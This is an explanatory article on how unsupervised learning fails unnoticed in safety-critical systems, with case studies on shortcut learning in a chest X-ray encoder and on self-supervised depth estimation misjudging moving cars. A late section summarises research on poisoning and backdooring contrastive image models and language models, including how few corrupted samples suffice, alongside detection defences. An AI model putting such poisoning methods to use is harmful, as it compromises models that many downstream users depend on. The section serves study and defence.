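# Unsupervised Learning in Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems: How It Fails Unnoticed and What Human Oversight Can Do

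## What learning without labels is, and why it is hard to validate

Unsupervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm fits a model to data that nobody has labelled with correct answers. The model may group the data, compress it, or predict one part of it from another. Engineers use it mainly because labelling data costs much more than recording it. A test car collects video all day, but somebody has to mark every pedestrian before the video can serve as labelled data.

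Models of this kind are now part of safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include cars, aircraft, factory robots, power plants and medical devices. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, examines how machine learning affects the safety of such systems. Its most important finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. Learning without labels widens this gap because training doesn't include the right answers that safety engineers most want to test against.

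### Three ways to learn from driving video

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training changes these numbers step by step to lower a single score, called the training objective, the loss or the cost function. Different kinds of learning differ in what goes into this score.

Supervised learning scores a model by comparing its output with a label. For a pedestrian detector, people draw a box around each person in thousands of street images and write "pedestrian" beside it. Training lowers the average of d(f(x), y) over all the images, where x is an image, f(x) is the set of boxes the model draws, y is the set people drew, and d measures how far apart the two sets are.

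Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without labels. One of its classic tasks is clustering, or grouping similar items. For example, a carmaker might cut its recorded drives into ten-second clips, describe each clip by a list of numbers and use K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the clips into 50 groups. K-means places 50 centre points and moves them until the sum of squared distances between each clip and its nearest centre stops falling. One group may turn out to contain clips of rain, and another may contain clips shot through a dirty lens. The algorithm only numbers the groups, so an engineer has to watch the clips to find out what each group represents.

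Self-supervised learning creates its training targets from the data. The algorithm hides part of each recording, such as a patch of the image or the next frame of the video, and the model has to fill it in. Training lowers the average of d(g(v), h), where v is the visible part, h is the hidden part, g(v) is the model's guess at h, and d measures how far the guess is from h. The guess is checked against the hidden pixels, but no person has labelled what those pixels show. *Position* (Lao, 2026), a paper about how computer vision researchers use these terms, follows common practice in treating self-supervised learning as part of unsupervised learning. This broader definition also suits questions of safety, because in either case training uses no human judgement about what is in front of the car.

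### Nobody labelling is not the same as nobody watching

"Supervision" can mean providing labels for training or having people watch a system at work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the second meaning when it quotes a definition of an autonomous system as one that acts "with little or no human supervision". A system can have either kind of supervision without the other. A driverless taxi operates unsupervised even if its pedestrian detector learned from a million hand-drawn boxes. A control-room alarm that learned from unlabelled pump readings uses unsupervised learning, but it is supervised in operation if two operators sit in front of it.

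Popular writing confuses learning without labels with operating without human oversight. *The pitfalls of unsupervised AI*, a TechTarget article for business readers, defines its subject as AI that learns from raw data without labelled examples, but its main example is Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. The article says commanders cannot easily inspect Maven's algorithms for bias, which may well be true, but it does not show that Maven learned without labels. The distinction matters because adding a human operator does not supply missing ground truth (the correct answer, obtained independently of the model), nor does adding labelled data provide human oversight.

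### Where such learning enters an autonomous system

The first place is the encoder, a model that turns an image or another sensor reading into a list of numbers for other models to use. Engineers can train it on unlabelled video by hiding parts of the video and having the encoder learn to predict them, then train a much smaller model on top of it for one job, such as spotting cyclists. Only this second stage uses labels. Nobody checks the encoder's numbers directly, because a single number usually means nothing to a person.

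Developers also reuse encoders that others have trained. Lao and his assistants manually reviewed all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title that appeared from 2020 to 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. A growing share relied on a model that someone else had already trained, and a few model families, such as DINO, CLIP and MoCo, accounted for much of that reliance. Lao worries that a new method may get scientific credit for strengths it inherited from such a model. Reuse also matters for safety, because if many products rely on the same few encoders, a blind spot in one encoder becomes a blind spot in every product built on it.

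A second entry point is the anomaly detector, which learns what normal data look like and scores how unusual a new input is. Used as a runtime monitor, it raises an alarm while the system is working. The National Academies committee wants every learned component to have such a detector beside it, but also gives a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Deep networks learn only the features that their training task requires. A network trained without labels learns enough to capture how its training data varied, so the detector may have no feature that registers a new object if the object differs in a way the training data never did. For example, a detector that has only seen vehicles carrying loads narrower than themselves could score a lorry with a long plank sticking out sideways as normal.

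A system can also keep learning after it enters service. The *Concept Paper* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which offers guidance to makers of aviation software, distinguishes offline learning, where the model is frozen at the end of development, from online learning, where its parameters keep changing on data from operation. Labels are rarely available during a drive or a flight, so a model that learns online has to do so largely without them. The National Academies committee recommends a slower "outer loop" in which engineers collect examples of whatever was new, retrain the model and validate it again. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, describes that loop as partly automated and partly a matter of human organisation.

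### From hazard to evidence

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how often a harm would occur and how bad it would be, and they count a system as safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. They follow a fixed order of steps, which the National Academies report describes at length. In outline, they identify a hazard, write a requirement that would keep its risk tolerable, and collect evidence that the finished system meets the requirement.

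When a car approaches a crossing at night, one hazard is that it fails to brake for a pedestrian. A requirement for the whole car might be that it stops short of the crossing whenever a person is on it. Engineers then derive requirements for the parts. For example, the camera's pedestrian detector might be required to miss no more than 1 in 10,000 people crossing within 40 metres (the figures are illustrative). The evidence that it meets this requirement consists of tests in which somebody knows whether a person was there.

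That last step involves two checks. Verification checks whether the engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system they specified does its job. A detector could pass verification but fail validation if, say, 40 metres turned out to be too short a distance for a wet road. Hodge and colleagues describe how the results go into a safety case, a file of evidence with a structured argument for why the system is acceptably safe. They want independent testers to verify the model on data that the training process never had access to. The National Academies committee goes further and wants the testing team to write its own requirements for data collection, so that the developers' oversights do not reappear in the test.

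Machine learning disrupts the middle of this scheme. An ordinary component has a written specification, but the committee writes that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Without labels, this assumption has little to apply to, because the examples still show what sort of inputs the system will meet but not what it should do with them.

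### What a low training loss shows

The committee notes that, in every kind of learning, zero loss on the training data does not guarantee zero loss on the images a network processes after deployment. Statisticians can prove bounds on the difference between the two losses, but the proofs rely on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

Learning without labels adds a second gap, between what the loss measures and what the system is required to do, and more data from the same roads does not close it. In supervised learning, the loss at least concerns the same kind of thing as the requirement. A team can run the detector on held-out labelled images and count missed pedestrians. If a team tests a self-supervised model on held-out images, it learns how well the model predicts hidden pixels in new images, which is useful but does not show how many pedestrians would be missed.

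EASA's definitions illustrate this, perhaps more clearly than the agency intended. In supervised learning, the cost function measures the difference between the model's output and the labelled data. In unsupervised learning, it indicates whether the model "has converged to a stable solution". The second definition is a little loose, because a cost function measures something definite, such as distance from a centre or error in a predicted pixel. Convergence only means that further training has stopped lowering that measure, and a model can converge without solving the problem its users need solved. Both definitions add that the algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase the model's accuracy. Labels make clear what accuracy refers to, but the unsupervised definition leaves open what the model is supposed to be accurate about.

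A model can score well on its training objective and still miss a pedestrian. An image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 2.07 million pixels. A distant pedestrian might fill a patch 20 pixels wide and 50 high, or roughly one two-thousandth of the image. If the objective is the average error over all pixels, replacing the pedestrian with empty road barely raises the error. A model that does this could easily score better than one that keeps the pedestrian but renders the trees slightly worse. Real objectives are often subtler, but Lao also points to work showing that training by reconstruction can favour features that are not the most informative ones for perception. Dietterich makes the more general point that machine-learning researchers have mostly looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

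Models trained without labels can still be tested. Whether a person was on the crossing does not depend on how the model learned, and a tester can establish it by looking, using a second sensor, or placing a dummy there. One consultant whom TechTarget interviewed says of these models that "There's no ground truth to grade against", and the article adds that supervised models fail detectably because someone can check their predictions against known outcomes. This confuses training with testing. A supervised model does not get labels on the road either, so its errors there can be just as hard to notice. Its developers do, however, have labelled data from training and can hold some of it back as a test. Developers of an unsupervised model have to build a labelled test set from scratch, and they may be tempted not to, because saving on labels was what made the method attractive.

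Labels can also be wrong. The National Academies committee lists missing or badly placed bounding boxes and incorrect labels among the causes of error in perception systems. A test set needs more careful labeling than this, because any mistake in it carries over into the safety case.

### How many checked cases a claim needs

If the testers have done all this and found no errors, they can put an upper limit on the model's error rate. Let p be the unknown chance that the model gets a case wrong, and suppose they check n independent cases. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the testers can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, so the error rate is below about 3/n. Medical statisticians use this bound, called the rule of three, for side effects that never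 appeared in a drug trial. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

To claim an error rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 for the pedestrian detector, the testers need 30,000 checked cases without an error, because 3/n must be no more than 0.0001. If they find one error, they need about 47,000 cases. Checking 30,000 cases at ten seconds each is feasible, since it would take one person two weeks. The National Academies committee gives a much lower error rate, 10⁻⁹, as a common target for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component, while the best image classifier on a standard benchmark is 97.0 percent accurate. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts errors per image and engineers usually count failures per hour of operation. By the rule of three, showing an error rate of no more than one in a billion cases would take three billion error-free cases,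 or more than 4,000 working years at ten seconds each.

Those numbers also assume more than they seem to:

- The cases have to be independent. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but they all come from one drive on one street in one sort of weather, and for this purpose they are closer to one case than to 30,000.
- The checkers have to catch the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, has its readers ask of any "zero events" result how thorough the methods of detection were. If a checker notices only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n.
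- The cases have to resemble actual use, including its rare corners. The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a given age or sex. If only 300 of the 30,000 crossings took place at night, the clean result puts the error rate at night below 1 in 100 and no lower.
- The model has to stay the same. A clean record belongs to the parameters that earned it, and a model that has since updated itself cannot simply inherit the record.

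The committee does not expect better learning algorithms alone to close a gap this large. It wants engineers to get the low failure rate from the whole system, for instance by adding radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) for when the camera fails. If two detectors each miss 1 person in 10,000 and their misses are unrelated, both miss about 1 person in 100 million. But misses can be related, because fog can impair more than one sensor, and two camera models built on the same encoder may well miss the same people.

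### Where people still supervise

Lao argues that people supervise a model even when nobody labels its data. They do so by choosing the data and the objective, and they mostly don't record having done so.

Lao observes that an image search for "tiger" returns tigers in the middle of the frame in a few standard poses, and a search for "cup" returns cups with the handle on the right. Photographers chose that framing and someone chose to keep the pictures, so a model trained on them learns these preferences even without labels, and some methods depend on them. Lao shows that the DINO family's performance on a standard classification test fell when the training set grew to include more generic images that did not centre on one object. This matters for cars because objects on a street are rarely in the middle of the frame.

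His best example of a problem with objectives is a road sign. Contrastive learning, a common self-supervised method, makes altered copies of each image and trains the encoder to give similar numbers to copies of the same image and different numbers to different images. One popular alteration is to flip the picture left to right. This is harmless for cats and chairs, but it turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign, and training pushes the encoder to give both the same numbers. If it succeeds fully, no downstream model can tell the signs apart, however many labels it has. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because the objective rewards treating the two signs alike. Whoever included flipping made a safety decision, but may not have been thinking about signs at the time.

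Lao agrees that all learning involves human choices, but he sees this as a reason to write them down, not as proof that the distinction is empty. He also answers the objection that only performance should count. That objection has some force in research but much less in safety work, because the rule of three shows how soon performance tests reach their limit. Beyond that point, an engineer has to reason from what is known about how the model was made. Lao proposes a short disclosure checklist that covers which pretrained models a method uses and whether they stay frozen, where the data came from and who filtered them, which alterations the model learned to ignore, and whether anyone tuned it on the evaluation data. He wrote the checklist for researchers, but it would need little change to become a list of questions for a certifier.

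His two entry points come at the start of a model's life cycle. Safety engineering adds three later ones, where people can still catch earlier errors.

| Point | What people decide there | For the driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What to record, keep and throw away | Add rural roads at night |
| Objective | What the score rewards and which differences it ignores | Stop flipping images that contain signs |
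| Testing | Which cases to check against ground truth | Count night crossings separately |
| Release | Whether the evidence meets the requirement, and under which conditions | Approve the car for dry motorways by day |
| Operation | When to override, stop or retrain | Stop the car and send the strange vehicle's images to the developers |

Errors cost least to fix early, as the National Academies report argues for engineering in general. But the people who choose the data and the objective have to guess what might go wrong, because they have not yet seen the model run. People who watch it in operation see the actual mistake but may have only a second or two to respond. They also tire and get overloaded, and the report cites studies in which human monitoring broke down as tasks grew more complex and each person had more robots to watch.

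## A chest X-ray model that matched images by their printed text

A product built on somebody else's encoder inherits that encoder's flaws. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) traced one such flaw from a general-purpose image encoder to a medical one, and then to a COVID-19 detector. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, but the figures here come from the preprint. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. A model shows a Clever Hans effect, or uses a shortcut, when it gets right answers from a feature that has nothing to do with the task. Researchers already knew of many examples in supervised learning. Shortcuts are harder to find in an encoder because its output is a list of numbers that nobody can mark right or wrong.

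### How PubMedCLIP learned from captions

Eslami, de Melo and Meinel built the medical encoder, PubMedCLIP, for software that answers questions about medical images (*Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*, 2021). They started from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on a very large number of images and accompanying texts from the internet, and trained it further on more than 80,000 captioned images from articles in PubMed, a database of medical literature. The images include ultrasound, MRI and mammograms as well as X-rays, so Kauffmann and colleagues are not quite right to describe the training data as a collection of X-ray scans. Doctors and scientists wrote the captions, which average 20 words, for their readers. Nobody labelled the images for training, which is why researchers usually count CLIP as self-supervised.

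CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce lists of numbers of the same length. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs (64 at a time for PubMedCLIP) and computes the similarity s(j, k) between every image j and every caption k. The loss for image j is

−log [ exp(s(j, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(j, k)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss is low when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the 63 others. A matching term compares each caption with all the images, and training lowers the average of the two.

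This formula doesn't specify what the similarity should be based on. It can be based on lung tissue, if the caption describes it, or equally on a word printed on the image, if that word helps to pick out the right caption. Printed words probably often help with images from the web, since a photograph of a shop sign tends to have a caption that names the shop.

### Two image sources and one classifier

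Early in the pandemic, there were few X-rays of confirmed COVID-19 patients. To simulate this shortage, Kauffmann and colleagues merged images from two collections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images that a single hospital had taken between 1992 and 2015, before the disease existed. A public collection on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, supplied 342 positive and 193 negative images from many sources.

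The team divided the images by patient, so that nobody appeared in both training and test data. All the positive images came from GitHub. The training set had 272 positives and 2,720 negatives, and 2,552 of the negatives (94 percent) came from NIH. The test set had 70 positives and 70 negatives, with 45 of the negatives from NIH and 25 from GitHub. Any feature that identified an image's source was therefore a strong predictor of its diagnosis.

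The researchers then trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, on PubMedCLIP's numbers. It computes f(x) = w·Φ(x) + θ, where Φ(x) is the encoder's list of numbers for scan x, w is a list of learned weights and θ is a constant. A positive f(x) means COVID-19. The same formula can also take the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(x)·Φ(xᵢ) + θ,

where the xᵢ are training scans and the αᵢ are weights. Written this way, the classifier scores a new scan by its similarity to scans with known diagnoses. If the encoder bases similarity on the wrong thing, the classifier does too.

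### Ten false alarms

The team reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the classifier gets right.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 140 | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only (all negative) | 100% | 0% |

With 70 negatives in the test set, a false positive rate of 14 percent means 10 false alarms. With 25 GitHub negatives, 40 percent also means 10. So every false alarm was a GitHub image, and the 45 faultless NIH images diluted the rate from 40 percent to 14. The overall accuracy implies that the classifier also missed 6 of the 70 positives, since 64/70 and 60/70 average 88.6 percent. (The same counts give 75.7 percent for the GitHub images, not the reported 75.2, but nothing hangs on the difference.)

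The test set is small, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If ten false alarms fell at random among the 70 negatives, the probability that all ten would be among the 25 GitHub images is C(25, 10)/C(70, 10), or about 1 in 120,000. The error rates are less certain. Ten errors in 25 images are compatible with a true rate of about 21 to 61 percent, and by the rule of three, no errors in the other 45 rules out only a rate above about 7 percent. Both estimates assume that the images are independent, which they may not be if some patients contributed several.

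The overall false positive rate also depended on the mix of test images. GitHub images made up 36 percent of the test negatives but only 6 percent of the training negatives. If the test set had kept the training proportions, as an ordinary random split would, the same classifier's rate would have been about 2.5 percent. Kauffmann and colleagues consider the GitHub images closer to real conditions because they come from many places, and conclude that a 40 percent false positive rate rules out any practical use as a diagnostic tool.

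### Tracing similarity back to pairs of image regions

Counting errors by source only works if somebody has recorded the sources and thinks to compare them. The team also used a method called BiLRP, which needs neither source records nor diagnoses. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed it to explain why a model rates two inputs as similar. It works as follows:

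1. The encoder turns images x and x′ into two lists of numbers. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives their dot product, y = Σₘ Φₘ(x)Φₘ(x′), which serves as the similarity score.
2. For each entry m, an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the number back through the network. It divides each unit's value among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. It does so separately for the two images.
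3. BiLRP multiplies the contribution of each pixel i in x by the contribution of each pixel i′ in x′ and adds the results over all the entries m. This gives a share of the similarity score for every pair of pixels.
4. Because there are far too many pairs to look at, the software groups pixels into patches, drops the pairs with shares near zero and draws lines between the rest.

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per scan, (3, 1) for one scan and (2, 1) for another. Their similarity is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. Suppose also that LRP attributes the 3 to a printed mark (2.5) and the lungs (0.5), the 2 to a printed mark (1.8) and the lungs (0.2), and both 1s entirely to the lungs. Pairing lungs with lungs then contributes 0.5×0.2 + 1×1 = 1.1 to the similarity, and pairing a mark with lungs contributes 1.4. Pairing mark with mark contributes 2.5×1.8 = 4.5, so the two scans are similar mostly because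 both have a mark.

Eberle and colleagues proved that the shares add up exactly to the similarity score in a common type of network, provided its layers add no constants. To check whether the shares were also correct, they trained a network to copy a hand-written similarity rule for which they knew the right explanation.

When Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of COVID-positive scans, the lines it drew connected the printed annotations in the two images. PubMedCLIP had correctly rated the scans as similar, but it did so because of the printed text rather than signs of disease. BiLRP revealed this without labels, though a person still had to look at the lines and recognise that the text was not evidence of disease.

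LRP heatmaps of the finished classifier help explain the false alarms. The classifier used annotations in the positive scans as evidence for COVID-19 and marks in the upper right corner as evidence against it. The marks on GitHub's negative scans did not match those on the NIH negatives, which made up the great majority of negative training examples. The classifier therefore had little evidence against COVID-19 in the GitHub negatives.

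### How far the X-ray evidence goes

Explanation methods can mislead. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that a feature's salience, not how informative it is for the task, drives the explanations these methods produce. White letters on a dark X-ray are very salient. Erasing the annotations and rerunning the classifier would have tested its reliance on them more directly, but the team reports no such test for the X-rays. The team does report that PubMedCLIP's numbers grouped the scans by source more than by diagnosis. This could reflect a reliance on printed text, but it could also reflect other differences between hospitals, such as their scanners.

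It is also unclear how much the encoder is to blame. Any classifier trained on the merged data could have improved its accuracy by using the source of an image, and the X-ray experiment has no supervised baseline for comparison. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of speech recordings, cites work by Haynes and colleagues on models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then fine-tuned to detect COVID-19. Covering the lungs in the X-ray did not affect the performance of some of these models. Most likely, the merge made a shortcut useful for classification, and PubMedCLIP provided one that was easy to use.

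### Logos on trucks, people with fish

The paper's experiments with ordinary photographs are better controlled, because they include a supervised baseline and change the suspect feature directly. The team compared four encoders with the same architecture. CLIP learned from captioned images, SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from images alone, and the baseline learned from ImageNet's labels. The team then trained two simple classifiers on top of each encoder, one to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and the other 16 kinds of fish.

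Using BiLRP, the researchers found that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a printed logo in the lower left corner. They then added a similar logo to all 400 truck test images, so that the logo no longer indicated a garbage truck. In the fish photographs, CLIP matched images by the face of the person holding the fish, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the person's body. For the fish test, the team kept only photographs with people in them and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the species.

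| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only photos with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is convincing because the team changed one feature and the errors moved in the direction that the BiLRP analysis predicted. The logo raised the number of errors with CLIP from 60 to 78. In 43 of those 78 errors (55 percent), the classifier called another kind of truck a garbage truck, compared with less than 15 percent of errors for the other encoders.

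The fish results are more mixed. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, but SimCLR lost only 3.6 and the supervised baseline 2.0. On photographs without people, the baseline lost 4.3 points, slightly more than SimCLR. The pattern of errors supports the team's account better than the averages do. More than 70 percent of the errors with SimCLR and Barlow Twins were photographs misclassified as one of the six species that most often appear with people. The share was 55 percent for the supervised baseline, so labels reduced the problem but did not remove it.

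Each encoder's shortcut comes from how it was trained. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and text, faces and other identifying details often help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match two altered copies of each photograph, including randomly cropped ones. A person in the middle of the picture tends to survive both crops and is enough to match them, so training does little to make the encoder represent the fish. A logo in a corner is often cropped out, which is probably why these two encoders largely ignored it. The choice of alterations thus affects which features an encoder learns, as when flipping images erases the difference between Lao's two road signs. On a car's camera, where a pedestrian may first appear at the edge of the frame, favouring the centre could be more dangerous than relying on logos.

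Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come more from the learning method than from the data. The differences between the encoders only partly support this, because CLIP and the supervised baseline also learned from different sets of images.

### Repairing the encoder

The team repaired CLIP by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. A feature map is a grid that records where in an image one learned pattern occurs.

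| Feature maps removed | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing one map recovered 3.3 of the 4.5 lost points, and removing five recovered all of them without lowering accuracy on the original images. Removing twenty lowered that accuracy to 81.2 percent, so whoever applies the repair needs a labelled test to decide how many maps to remove. The paper reports no such repair for PubMedCLIP, so whether it would have prevented the ten false alarms is unknown.

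The researchers argue for fixing the encoder rather than the classifiers built on it, because otherwise every downstream developer has to find and fix the same flaw. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account of the study by BIFOLD, the team's Berlin institute, traces PubMedCLIP's use of text to CLIP and calls such foundation models a "single point of failure". Further training on 80,000 medical images did not remove this reliance on text. A hospital that used PubMedCLIP to look for lung nodules, for example, could inherit the flaw without ever having seen the COVID-19 data.

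Repairing an encoder at the source is difficult because one product can need a feature that another misuses as a shortcut. Removing the encoder's text features would suit a hospital, since reading text does not help diagnose pneumonia, but could be dangerous in a car that has to obey a "No entry" sign. A supplier might therefore have to offer versions with and without text features. Developers who switch to the repaired encoder also have to validate their products again.

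### The same weakness in newer encoders

All the encoders in these photograph tests used ResNet-50, an architecture that vision transformers have largely replaced in newer systems. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in CLIP models that use vision transformers. These models contain attention heads, small units that gather information from different parts of an image, and a few heads in the later layers passed on information about printed text. When the researchers switched off at most about a tenth of the heads, accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points on photographs with misleading words pasted over them, and fell by less than one point on the same photographs without the words.

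They also tested WhyLesionCLIP, an encoder for diagnosing skin lesions. Adding misleading text to the images cut its accuracy by up to 22 percent, and switching off the text heads recovered up to 19 percent, so this medical model had also inherited a flaw from CLIP. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a way to find such heads without labels and weaken them while the model is in use. It reports improvements of up to 46.9 percent on images with misleading text and at most a 1 percent loss in general accuracy.

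These repairs have gaps. Hufe and colleagues block the path by which text reaches the encoder's summary of the whole image, but many vision-language systems also use the encoder's numbers for individual patches, which text can still affect. Neither paper tests an encoder for driving, and both test words that somebody added to mislead the model, whereas the annotations on the X-rays were there for ordinary reasons.

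Models can learn shortcuts from audio as well as images. *All I Hear is Noise* cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which a model detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100 percent accuracy from only the silent parts of speech recordings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the risk of shortcuts grows when training data are scarce and come from different equipment and protocols, as they did in the merged X-ray collection.

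### Flaws that somebody plants

The shortcuts described so far arose by accident, but an attacker can also plant one by adding corrupted examples to the training data, which is called poisoning. Collections of images and captions from the web are vulnerable because they are too large for anyone to review. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) found that corrupting 0.01 percent of a collection of three million pairs was enough to create a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden shortcut that makes the model misclassify any image carrying a certain mark. To make the model misclassify one particular image, corrupting 0.0001 percent could be enough. Comparable earlier attacks on supervised models had needed about 1 percent.

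The attacks did not always succeed, and the researchers ran them on models they had trained themselves. The corrupted models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary test images, which matters most for validation because testing on images without the mark cannot reveal the backdoor. Similarly, testing on only NIH images could not have revealed PubMedCLIP's false alarms.

More recent evidence suggests that adding clean data may not help much. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 corrupted documents compromised language models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of corrupted documents rather than their share of the training data. The figure may not carry over to image encoders, but Carlini and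 Terzis had already found that a collection five times as large was not much harder to poison. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, considers poisoning at web scale practical.

Defences have improved as well. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that corrupted examples can be detected because they have few close neighbours once a model has turned them into numbers. One of their detectors measures the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour, divides it by the same measurement for each of its k nearest neighbours, and averages the results. A score well above 1 means the example is unusually isolated. With detectors of this kind, four high-end graphics processors can screen a million or more images in about 15 minutes.

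The researchers also ran their detector on the original, untampered version of a widely used public collection. They found a backdoor that apparently nobody had intended, and it had already passed into a popular model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

Isolation suggests corruption but doesn't prove it, and an attacker who knows about the detector may try to make the planted examples blend in. Rare but genuine images can be isolated too. In driving videos, these might include a lorry with a plank sticking out sideways. A filter that deleted every outlier could remove some of the cases a safety engineer most wants to keep, so somebody would have to look at the flagged images before deleting them.

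## Depth estimation from driving video and the problem of moving cars

A driving system has to know how far away the car in front is, and a single camera does not measure distance. Lidar does, but *LiDARTouch* (Bartoccioni, Zablocki and colleagues, 2021) notes that a dense lidar often costs more than the car that carries it. Researchers therefore use self-supervised learning to train networks on ordinary driving video to estimate depth, the distance to whatever each pixel shows. The method works well on most of a street scene but misjudges the distance to moving cars, an error that an engineer can derive before collecting any data.

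### Rebuilding one frame from another

Zhou, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video*, trained such a system on nothing but video from a moving camera. Their method works as follows:

1. A depth network takes one frame, I, and estimates a depth D(p) for every pixel p.
2. A pose network takes the same frame and a neighbouring one and estimates T, the camera's movement and rotation between them.
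3. The software puts each pixel at its estimated depth in three-dimensional space, applies the camera's movement and computes where that point should appear in the neighbouring frame. The formula is p′ ~ K T D(p) K⁻¹ p, where K holds the camera's focal length and image centre.
4. It copies the colour at p′ back to p. Doing this for every pixel gives a rebuilt frame, Î.
5. Training adjusts both networks to lower the photometric loss, Σ |I(p) − Î(p)|, which is the total difference in colour between the real frame and the rebuilt one.

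A wrong depth usually produces a colour mismatch between video frames, so reducing the loss tends to improve the depth estimates. After training, the depth network can estimate depth from a single image.

Zhou and colleagues list three assumptions behind the loss: nothing in the scene moves, nothing visible in one frame is hidden in the other, and surfaces look the same from every angle. Traffic constantly violates the first assumption.

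Video from one camera also does not determine the overall scale. If the networks double every depth and the distance the camera travelled, the rebuilt frame stays the same. For testing, Zhou and colleagues scaled each depth map so that its median matched the true median, and many later papers do this too. A car on the road has no true median to match, so these test results leave out the scale error that would occur in driving. Some later methods get the scale from the vehicle's speed.

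### Why a car ahead can end up at infinity

Suppose a car is at distance Z, and the camera advances by d between two frames. An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the car stands still, its distance falls to Z − d and its image grows by a factor of Z/(Z − d). If the car also advances, by v, its distance falls only to Z − d + v, and its image grows by a factor of Z/(Z − d + v).

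The photometric loss attributes all of this growth to the camera's movement. The depth that fits best is therefore the distance Z′ at which a stationary object would grow by the same factor:

Z′/(Z′ − d) = Z/(Z − d + v), which gives Z′ = Z·d/(d − v).

The table shows this for a car 20 metres away when the camera moves forward 1 metre per frame, which is 36 km/h at ten frames a second.

| What the car does between frames | Growth of its image | Distance that fits |
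|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 5.3% | 20 m |
| Advances 0.5 m | 2.6% | 40 m |
| Advances 0.9 m | 0.5% | 200 m |
| Advances 1 m | None | Infinite |
| Approaches by 1 m | 11.1% | 10 m |

In the third row, the rebuilt image of the car is perfect because 200/199 equals 20/19.9. The loss on the car's pixels is zero at 200 metres and higher at the correct 20 metres, so training pushes the network away from the right answer. The car would have to be ten times as wide to fill the same part of the image from 200 metres, but the loss has no term for how wide cars are.

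The error can also spread to cars that are not moving. *Mining Supervision for Dynamic Regions in Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single frame does not show whether an object is moving. The depth network can therefore only learn the depth that usually fitted similar-looking objects in training. If most of the cars ahead in the training video were driving at about the camera's speed, the network could place a car stopped in a traffic jam too far away, when the distance matters most.

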